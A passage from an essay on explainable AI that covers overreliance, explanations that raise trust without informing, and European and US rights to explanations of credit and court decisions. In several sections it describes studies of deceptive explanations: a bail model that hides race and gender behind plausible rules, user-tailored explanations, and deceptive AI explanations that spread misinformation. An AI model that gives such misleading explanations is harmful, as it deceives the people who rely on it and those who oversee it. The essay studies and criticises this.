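People may follow advice because checking it is too much trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can happen even when people know exactly how accurate they and the AI are. Suppose a loan officer gains γ from a right decision, loses β from a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ on studying an application. If the officer cares only about these costs and benefits, following the AI is worthwhile when

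P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where *P*_AI and *P*_H are the chances that the AI and the officer are right. With a gain and a loss of 1 each and an effort cost of 0.2, the last term is 0.1. An officer who would be right 85% of the time after studying the application will therefore accept advice that is right only 76% of the time.

An explanation can change this calculation by making the answer quicker to check. If the system lists an applicant's income as 40,000 and displays the payslip, the officer can verify the figure in seconds. If the explanation is that a missed payment lowered the score by 10 points, the officer learns something about the model but still doesn't know whether the applicant would repay. The officer would have to study the application anyway to find out whether the advice is right, and would have spent extra time on the explanation.

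An important reason for the small average effect may be that most explanations in the earlier sections describe how a model reached its answer without giving evidence that the answer is correct. Even a perfectly faithful attribution of a wrong score may contain nothing that a person would recognise as a mistake.

The stakes also matter, because a larger γ or β makes effort more worthwhile. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to overrely on AI when a mistake would be embarrassing, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when judging the sentiment of a tweet. Experiments with small payments may therefore overestimate how much a doctor who fears harming a patient would overrely on AI, and may underestimate how much an official with 60 cases to finish by evening would.

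### Paying people to think

Holstein and colleagues tested whether bonuses for independent work would reduce overreliance on AI. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation, and could accept the answer or work out their own.

One group earned the same reward for every right answer. A second group earned a smaller reward, plus a bonus whenever they chose to work independently and were right. A third group could earn a bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The share of answers that people accepted without trying themselves was 50.5% in the first group, 13.0% in the second and 19.9% in the third.

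Paying a bonus on every image partly backfired. Many participants said they were working independently but gave the AI's answer to collect the money. The targeted bonus worked better. On images where people tend to beat the AI, accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 49.9% with no bonus. Overall accuracy was only one percentage point higher, at 65.3%, and participants completed fewer images.

Holstein and colleagues describe these gains in accuracy as statistically significant, but the overall gain is only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small could normally be due to chance. The fall in reliance is much too large to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that incentives change how often people accept advice, and weaker evidence that incentives improve people's decisions.

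### Thinking before accepting

A method that needs fewer resources is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, cognitive forcing and second opinions improved appropriate reliance. Deductive explanations, which argue from a general rule to the case, also helped. Explanations based on features or similar examples had no effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty.

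Each of these findings comes from only a few experiments, mostly with novices. In 20 of the 22 studies, researchers also asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, to measure whether the advice changed their minds. This is a mild form of cognitive forcing, which a loan officer who sees the score immediately on opening a file does not get. People in these experiments may therefore rely on AI more carefully than they would at work.

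An explanation can also discourage thinking. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with AI help and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. People who found the system more transparent tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes went with following more wrong recommendations. Apart from these links, people who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured the attitudes, so other differences between participants could account for some of the links. Still, such opposing effects would help to explain an average effect close to zero.

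Haag suggests that an explanation's effect also depends on how well its information fits the task. In a study of medical images by Herm (2023), people did better with explanations of why the model had chosen an answer than with fuller accounts of how it worked. But Bauer and colleagues (2023) found that explaining why a model chose its answer changed how people weighed information in an investment task and sometimes made their decisions worse. An explanation that helped radiologists therefore may not help a bank's loan officers.

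### How much an ideal user could gain

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, either the explanation was poor or there was little to gain. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman have proposed a benchmark to tell these apart. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman writes that the researcher first states the task as a decision problem, which consists of the possible actions, the uncertain fact on which the best action depends, the information available, and a rule for scoring each action. For a loan, the actions are to approve or refuse, the uncertain fact is whether the applicant would repay, and the score could be 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.

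The benchmark then uses an imaginary ideal decision-maker who knows how often every kind of applicant repays and always picks the action with the best expected score. For this person, a typical explanation is worthless. An attribution or counterfactual *z* comes from the applicant's features *x* and the model's output *f*(*x*), so it contains nothing that the features do not:

P(repays | x, z) = P(repays | x)

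A real loan officer can still benefit from an explanation, because the officer doesn't know all the repayment rates and may overlook information in the file. The explanation can draw attention to that information and help the officer compare the model's use of a feature with their own. The ideal decision-maker provides an upper limit on how much these benefits could be worth.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities, which an invented bank can illustrate:

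| Quantity | What the researcher compares | Right decisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | an ideal user who knows only the overall repayment rate, and one who also sees the features | 80% and 88% | 8 points |
| Potential complementary value | an ideal user who sees only the officers' judgements, and one who also sees the features | 84% and 88% | 4 points |
| Behavioural value | real officers with the features and prediction, and real officers who also see the explanation | 85% and 85.5% | 0.5 points |

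The theoretic value shows whether the details of individual applications matter much for the decision. If 99% of applicants repaid, approving everyone would be right 99% of the time, and no explanation could improve on that by more than one percentage point. The potential complementary value shows how much useful information the officers' judgements leave out. An experiment measures the behavioural value, which corresponds to Haag's comparison with advice alone.

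The explanation's behavioural value was only half a point, but that was a sixth of the possible improvement, because the officers with advice alone were already within 3 points of the ideal user. If the ideal user had scored 95%, the same half point would have been a twentieth of the possible improvement, and the bank would have good reason to redesign the explanation or train its officers to use it.

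Hullman recommends that developers calculate the theoretic and complementary values before they show anyone the explanation. To calculate the complementary value, they first need people's own judgements on some cases. If either value is low, the task is a poor test of explanations. Checking this would prevent some uninformative experiments. Differences in room for improvement between tasks also make an average such as Haag's 0.09 harder to interpret, because a small effect means something different when little improvement is possible. The calculation needs plenty of reliable data. With few past loans, a researcher could mistake chance patterns for information that an ideal user would have used. Guo, Ustun and Hullman provide methods to guard against this.

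An estimate of how likely the prediction is to be correct can directly inform the decision of even an ideal user who doesn't already have it. Yet confidence scores made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, so real users may not use information that would help an ideal one. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such estimates as explanations.

The benchmark also depends on the scoring rule. One reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that the system rejected an applicant for poor job security, and that the applicant's job was less secure because the applicant was trans. The officer approves the loan. If the applicant then defaults, the approval is a mistake under a benchmark that scores only repayment, although the officer may have used the explanation as the bank's customers would want. Hullman agreed that a fuller account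 should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision problem wrongly, and said the paper ends by discussing them. In those cases, somebody has to establish which criteria the score should reward before an experiment can show whether explanations improve decisions.

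## Explanations that raise trust without informing

Explanations do little to make people's decisions more accurate, but they often increase people's trust in a system. A bank might count the added trust as a success, since customers who trust its decisions complain less. The customers learn something if the explanation shows them that the bank uses criteria they accept. But if any official-sounding reason would have raised their trust as much, they still know nothing about how the bank decides, and they are less likely to ask.

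### A test for the appearance of transparency

If empty or false explanations raise trust or acceptance as much as faithful ones do, the explanations create only an appearance of transparency. A researcher could test this with three versions of a bank's letter refusing a loan. The first would contain only the refusal. The second would add a true reason, that a missed payment took 10 points off the applicant's score. The third would add only that the application did not meet the bank's lending criteria, which every refused applicant already knows.

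Suppose applicants who get only a refusal rate their trust at 3.0 out of 7, while those given a truthful reason and those given an empty one both rate it at 4.2. The truthful reason raised trust no more than the empty one, so its content did not produce the gain. If applicants given the empty reason had rated their trust at 3.1, the content would have mattered. A study without the empty-reason group would find a gain of 1.2 points in both cases, so researchers could not tell whether the content mattered.

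This test doesn't show whether the trust is warranted, because that depends on the decisions. To find out, a researcher has to know which decisions were right and check whether explanations raise acceptance of those more than of the wrong ones. An explanation can fail this check even if it is faithful.

### Empty reasons and broken references

In a well-known 1978 experiment on empty reasons, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". When the person had 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. People apparently look harder at a reason when agreeing is more inconvenient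 for them. A refused applicant may therefore be harder to satisfy with an empty reason than a loan officer who is working through many files.

In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations, which sound like reasons but give no information, in a program that recommended food. People trusted the program about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, but only 30 people took part, too few to show that the two produced equal trust.

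*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) used a much larger sample of 4,927 people, representative of US adults. Participants rated how accurate, believable and trustworthy answers from Google's AI search were. Some saw answers with references, and the researchers randomly varied whether these were valid or were broken, invalid or invented. References raised trust equally whether or not they were valid. A reference does not explain how the system reached its answer, but it is presented as a basis for the answer. By the test above, these references created only an appearance.

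Participants could have checked by clicking on the links, but people who trusted the AI more spent less time evaluating its answers. Length may have a similar effect to references. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when the explanations are long.

### A biased bail model with a respectable explanation

A false explanation can do more harm than an empty one because it can hide a criterion people would object to. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then explained the model using features people expect to see, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court, and left out race and gender.

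The explanation was a set of if-then rules that imitated the model's decisions, and the researchers measured its quality by how often the rules agreed with the model. They prove that an explanation can agree with the model in every case and still mislead. For example, suppose a lender refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, and exactly those people rent from one housing association. The explanation "we refuse tenants of this association" would predict every decision correctly but give the wrong reason.

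In practice the agreement only has to be good enough. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that a misleading explanation exists whenever

L + 2 × R + A ≤ T

Here *L* is the error of the best simple explanation with no features banned, and *R* is the error of the best model that imitates the original without using the banned features. *A* is the accuracy that a simple explanation of this imitation loses because of the ban, and *T* is the error that users will tolerate. With *L* at 4%, *R* at 2% and *A* at 1%, the left side is 9%, so users who tolerate 10% can be misled. *R* is small whenever the other features can substitute for race, which is common in data about people.

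The participants were 47 law students, according to Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* They were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the misleading explanation as after seeing the model's actual rules. Since trust cannot exceed 100%, at most about 10% of those who saw the actual rules can have trusted it. The students recognised a bad criterion when they saw one, but they could not know that the explanation had hidden it. The study is one of the few in which the trust can be called unwarranted, because the participants' own judgment of the actual rules provides the standard.

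*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) similarly reports that deceptive explanations made people more likely to believe misinformation.

### Reasons written after the answer

Language models can produce convincing reasons even when nobody intends to deceive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which people with a secondary education judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. Most of them could not solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The table shows how many answers people accepted in each group of about 25.

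| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations persuaded without informing. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of right answers by more. The full reasoning widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as the two-sided arguments did. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements,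 so a 10-point difference between two gaps could easily be due to chance.

Participants' ratings of the explanations are a stronger sign of false transparency. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model wrote the argument afterwards, so it could not describe how the first model had reached its answer. The full reasoning came from the model that gave the answer, though it may not be faithful either. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although half of all the answers in the experiment were wrong.

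Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones. An applicant who receives one letter likewise has nothing to compare it with. Side-by-side comparison might help, but only to a degree. Participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) saw pairs of responses of unequal quality and did not always trust the better one more.

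### Telling people that the system shares their criteria

Someone who wants to know whether a system follows their criteria will naturally compare its stated reasons with their own. A provider can defeat this check by adjusting the reasons to the reader. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested what happens then. They first had 167 people make decisions without AI and estimated from these how much weight each person gave to each consideration. They then mixed those weights with the AI's own:

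explanation = α × user's weights + (1 − α) × AI's weights

At α = 0 the explanation reflects the AI's criteria, and at α = 1 it reflects the user's. In the loan example, suppose a loan officer thinks that model A counts missed payments too heavily. The officer would divide the applicant's 23-point shortfall differently:

| | AI's weights (α = 0) | Mixed (α = 0.75) | Officer's weights (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
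| Income | −5 | −10.25 | −12 |
| Savings | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −4.75 | −3 |
| Total | −23 | −23 | −23 |

The score is 18 and the AI recommends refusal in every column. The officer reads the explanation to find out whether the system's criteria differ from their own, and only the first column would show that they do.

Participants made 50 decisions with AI advice, ten at each of five values of α, and did not know that the researchers were adjusting the explanations. The AI's predictions never changed. Participants agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75 when predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and once it reached 0.25 when predicting whether someone would want a second date.

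In a third task with higher stakes, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement did not change significantly, which is reassuring, but trust and satisfaction still rose. Participants thought better of the system because of explanations that did not give its real reasons, and that could affect how closely they check it next time. Yang and colleagues also found that closer matching made participants more uniformly susceptible, so differences between people offered less protection.

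When the participants learned what had happened, 71.8% objected to such adjustments in high-stakes decisions. For those decisions, 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory. They expected disclosure even for tasks where they found the adjustment acceptable.

Some researchers bias explanations for the user's benefit. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) examines a system that selects explanations to steer people towards better decisions. The system helped people who followed its guidance, but some who distrusted the AI went against its advice and decided worse than if they had accepted it. The designer also has to know which decision is better, which is what people disagree about when they dispute the criteria.

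### Unfavourable court rulings

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment that University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised in November 2026. In it, 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court ruling made with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

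The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The general explanation therefore reduced the intention to appeal 86% as much as the specific one, although knowing how an AI works gives litigants little reason to think that the ruling in their case was right.

The experiment can't show whether the added trust was warranted, because no group received an empty or false explanation and the researchers did not compare correct rulings with mistaken ones. Fewer appeals would save people with hopeless cases time and money, but would leave more mistakes uncorrected. Participants were also imagining a ruling. Even with an explanation, their average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale.

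The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of being respected. They measured this feeling and did not assign it at random, so people who already trusted the court may have answered both sets of questions more favorably. If respect does explain most of the effect, a courteous letter with no information might raise trust nearly as much as an explanation, which the study could have tested by giving such a letter to a fourth group.

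General descriptions of AI don't always raise trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, Google's standard text about how its AI search works didn't change trust on average, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. Readers of search results had lost nothing, so they may not have felt owed an explanation.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations raised trust whether they were presented as rules, pictures or prose. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that people tolerate a model's errors more readily when its process seems transparent. That tolerance is desirable only if the errors are acceptable. Like the court experiment, these studies don't show whether a false explanation would have had the same effect.

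### Perceived and actual fairness

People's sense of fairness is also an unreliable guide to whether a system treats them fairly. In Pfeuffer and colleagues' experiment with 929 people, AI systems allocated resources with varying degrees of transparency. The strongest single predictor of how fair participants found a system was whether the outcome favoured them. People can therefore see a biased system that approves them as fairer than an impartial one that refuses them.

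*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people regard AI judges as less fair than human ones, and that more interpretable rulings narrow the gap. This matters to courts, which depend on public acceptance. But a more interpretable ruling may still be biased.

An explanation can show whether a system is fair only if it can lower trust. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Alex Chan, 2026) provides evidence that some explanations can. Participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when an explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, even though following the recommendation would have maximised profit.

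However, according to Harvard D3, only about 45% of participants chose to see the explanations, while about 80% chose to see the risk scores. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the risk scores and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were framed as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden, so they were probably avoiding knowledge of discrimination in particular. If a bank ties its loan officers' pay to repayment, few of them may look at the explanations it offers, even if those explanations are faithful.

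### Rewarding explanations for being convincing

Developers often make the problem worse by choosing explanation methods for their plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their methods quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

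Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a microscope or an MRI scanner, which should show what is there. For the network that relied on the word "portable" in X-rays, a faithful heat map would highlight that word, while an unfaithful one might highlight the lungs. An expert would also mark the lungs, so a developer who selects for plausibility would pick the unfaithful method and miss the network's fault.

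Selecting explanations for plausibility also makes the arguments for wrong decisions more convincing. In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, an officer who gives way equally often to right and wrong advice can't make more than 80 right decisions, the number the system would make alone. To exceed 80, an officer who gives way to 40% of wrong advice has to give way to more than 70% of right advice. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of both results. An explanation therefore helps only if it tends to be less convincing when the system is wrong.

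They also argue that plausible explanations eventually destroy trust in the whole system, because people feel betrayed when they discover a wrong decision that came with a good explanation. This seems right for doctors, who often learn what happened to a patient, but it is less likely for refused loan applicants, who never find out whether they would have repaid.

Jin and colleagues argue that people can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. This answers a possible objection that implausible explanations are useless because people can't make sense of them. For example, if a network recognises bees by the flowers around them, a heat map over the petals may be puzzling, but a caption that names the flowers makes it clear how the network reasons and that its reasoning is bad.

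People can legitimately use plausibility to test a model, as Bang and colleagues did when they detected the coloured squares. If the explanation method is faithful but an explanation is implausible, it is a mistake to change the method instead of the model.

Explanations can be rewarded for other qualities. Steyvers and colleagues helped people judge which answers to believe by making explanations match the model's confidence. An explanation that only makes people feel better informed gets no credit under the benchmark in Guo, Ustun and Hullman's *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2026).

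### What the provider stands to gain

The company that runs a system usually also chooses which explanations to give for its decisions. Like Kenji's employer, it can give a true reason and leave out the one that would be grounds for complaint. Martens and colleagues call this cherry-picking and warn that poor explanations can create an illusion of accountability.

A lender can reach the same result without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose it tests several refusal letters and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints. If applicants cannot tell faithful reasons from plausible ones, the lender will end up choosing the letter with the most plausible reasons, and the manager running the test may believe that this letter is simply the clearest.

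Li and Aral found that highlighting how certain the AI was about parts of its answer reduced trust, even when the highlighting also marked passages in which it was confident. A company that wants trust would therefore add references, without much reason to pay for checking them. It would also remove the signs of uncertainty, even though readers could have used them.

### When more trust is a good thing

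An explanation that raises trust can help people who trust a system too little. Li and Aral's participants trusted the same information less when they believed AI had produced it than when it appeared as ordinary search results. If the information was sound, they trusted it too little. But raising trust is safe only when someone has established by other means that the system deserves more, because invalid references would have raised trust too.

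Reasons can also matter to people apart from any effect on accuracy. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish two values in letting people contest a court's decision: correcting errors and respecting the dignity of the people involved. A losing litigant who receives the real reasons has been treated as someone able to assess them, even if the ruling stands. Metikoš and van Domselaar also ask whether an explanation must be faithful to serve this purpose, or whether a plausible approximation is enough. A simplified explanation could still show respect, but a knowingly false one could not, even if it made its reader feel respected, which is the feeling the Dublin experiment measured.

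*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people need justifications of a system as well as explanations. A justification can be just as uninformative as an explanation, but it commits the institution to a purpose that others can hold it to.

The same is true of the reasons for individual decisions, so even an unconvincing explanation has some value once it is on record. Suppose a bank writes to 5,000 refused applicants that missed payments were the main reason. No applicant can check this from a single letter, but a supervisor with access to the model could rerun 200 of the files, changing one feature at a time. If another feature usually matters more, the bank has put thousands of false statements in writing. If the bank had given no reasons, the supervisor would have no such statements to test. The check works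 only if the bank has kept the version of the model that made the decisions and someone outside the bank has the authority to run it.

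## Law and the right to challenge a decision

A supervisor can order a bank to rerun old applications, but a refused applicant has only the rights the law provides. For that applicant, the fourth step in the argument from explanations to aligned decisions depends on whether they can use those rights to get a wrong decision reversed.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The agency replied that its method was a trade secret. It had told her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal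 court held that this was not enough for her to understand the score.

The agency disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed to see her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had given CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract.

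The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered the Vienna court's questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives CK a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The agency must explain even a complex system, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. Model A's three terms might meet this standard, but a printout of 500 decision trees would not.

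The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, since a plausible reason that played no part in the score would not satisfy them. The CJEU added that the agency must explain any difference between the profile that led to the refusal and the result it had reported to CK. However, the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or require the agency to give CK the means to check the explanation herself. She can use her right of access to check whether her data are correct, but she will probably need an authority or a court to find out whether the explanation matches the model.

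The judgment also suggests that the Vienna court could choose to accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual. But a single counterfactual may not meet the ruling's other requirements, because it can leave out data that the company used, such as the missed payment under model B.

The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access to information if this would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. CK may never see the formula, but the authority or court can compare it with what the agency told her.

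### Three European rights to an explanation

CK's case concerned Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to information about automated decisions. Under Article 22, a company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

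These rights cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. Since the SCHUFA ruling in 2023, that includes a score on which a lender draws strongly, but Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, closes much of this gap for consumer loans. As Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Article 18(8) applies whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing.

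Article 86 of the AI Act also covers cases where a person makes the final decision. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for credit scoring, recruitment and many welfare uses.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | those that rely on a high-risk system, have such effects and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights |
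| What the person can have explained | the logic applied, its significance and the expected consequences | the assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Means of challenge | human intervention, stating a view, contesting | stating a view, asking for a review | none in this article |

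Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation, so Górski concludes that credit scoring falls under the directive. Article 86 matters more to rejected job candidates, because no equivalent directive covers hiring and a human often makes the decision. It gives those candidates a right to an explanation but no right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

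The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed much of the AI Act. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. On that wording, Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date.

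However, Article 6, the rule that classes these uses as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and was postponed to December 2027. A company could argue that until then no system listed in Annex III is legally high-risk, so Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any of them. A rejected candidate could answer that Article 86 refers to the Annex III list directly. The candidate's reading seems better, since otherwise leaving Article 86 in place would have had no effect, but a court may have to decide.

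### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. A lender may not simply say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The letter in the earlier test of transparency, which said only that the application did not meet the bank's lending criteria, would therefore be unlawful.

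The required reasons can still explain little. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may also choose the principal reasons in different ways, for example by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. If the average applicant has savings of 3,000, the refused applicant's 4,000 is an advantage and wouldn't be listed as a reason. If those who just passed average 6,000, the same savings put the applicant 4 points below their average under model A and could appear in the letter as a reason for refusal.

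In guidance from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons for denying credit. Lenders could not use a model if they were unable to identify the specific reasons for a denial, and they could not choose the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the actual reason. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to do so when nobody can interpret the model.

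These rules give the applicant reasons but no general right to have the lender reconsider. Colorado's legislature passed an act in 2024 to add such a right for high-risk AI systems. As first passed, the act entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act, then passed a new statute on the subject in 2026.

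### Correct by the bank's own standards

Reasons can serve recourse or contestation. An applicant who contests a refusal, instead of saving another 6,000 to overcome it, says that the bank should have approved the loan as things stood. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, observe that researchers have studied recourse in detail but have rarely defined what would make a challenge succeed. They propose to judge a decision by the standards of whoever made it, and they distinguish three decisions:

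- The normatively correct decision depends on the fact the bank cares about. It is to approve if this applicant would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision depends on what the applicant's features justify. It is to approve if *p*(*x*) > τ, where *p*(*x*) is the true share of people with features *x* who repay and τ is the bank's threshold.
- The actual decision is to approve if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is the data on file.

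Suppose the bank requires a chance of repayment above 80%, and it refuses an applicant because its model estimates 70%. If 85% of people with the applicant's features repay, the refusal is epistemically incorrect, because the applicant meets the bank's requirement. If 60% repay, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively incorrect if this applicant is one of those who would repay.

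"Normatively correct" here means only that a decision fits the bank's own aim, whether or not that aim is good. This definition is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank will find it hard to dismiss an argument that it has broken its own rule.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

Applicants often contest a decision by comparing its explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in German credit records, where a decision tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people would conclude that something had gone wrong, but that leaves open whether this is a reason to approve the smaller loan.

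According to their proofs, it isn't, even if common sense is right. A counterfactual shows two similar cases with different outcomes. Model B would refuse the applicant with savings of 4,900 and approve the applicant with savings of 5,000. If two such people deserve the same decision, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval.

An explanation from LIME gives even less. For the German applicant, LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, as if asking for more money made repayment more likely. When LIME fits the model closely enough, a weight with the wrong sign proves that some of the model's estimates for similar applicants are wrong, but the decisions based on those estimates may still be right. For example, Model C's points for income fall as income rises from 40,000 to 45,000, which makes little sense. But the model would refuse the applicant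 at every income in that range, and all of those refusals may be right.

The third method, Anchors, looks for a short rule that nearly always determines the model's decision in similar cases. Under one such rule in the German records, the model refused loans of more than 31.5 months to people with a certain checking account status. A loan officer might believe that applicants with enough savings deserve approval even for long loans. Ten training cases met the conditions of both rules, so if the officer is right, the model treats some people wrongly, though the applicant in question might not be one of them.

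This last argument has an exception: if the officer's rule is correct and the applicant meets it, the refusal itself is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove their point with an example of someone who does not meet the rule. But an applicant who does meet it could win by citing the rule and the refusal, so the Anchor would still add little.

The German tree is also a weak model. It was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. A bank's real model would probably behave less oddly, although the proofs don't depend on this example.

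A model's error on a nearby case may still help justify a review of the decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision. If a model rates a loan as safer when the amount rises by 38 marks, that seems a good reason for someone to look at the file. A counterfactual about race, like Kenji's, can do more than prompt a review, because it gives grounds for complaint even if the model's prediction was right.

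Applicants often need more facts than a counterfactual provides. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. A counterfactual could show that Behm's test result kept him from getting an interview, but not that his bipolar disorder explained the result or that the disorder had no bearing on the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help show this.

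### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

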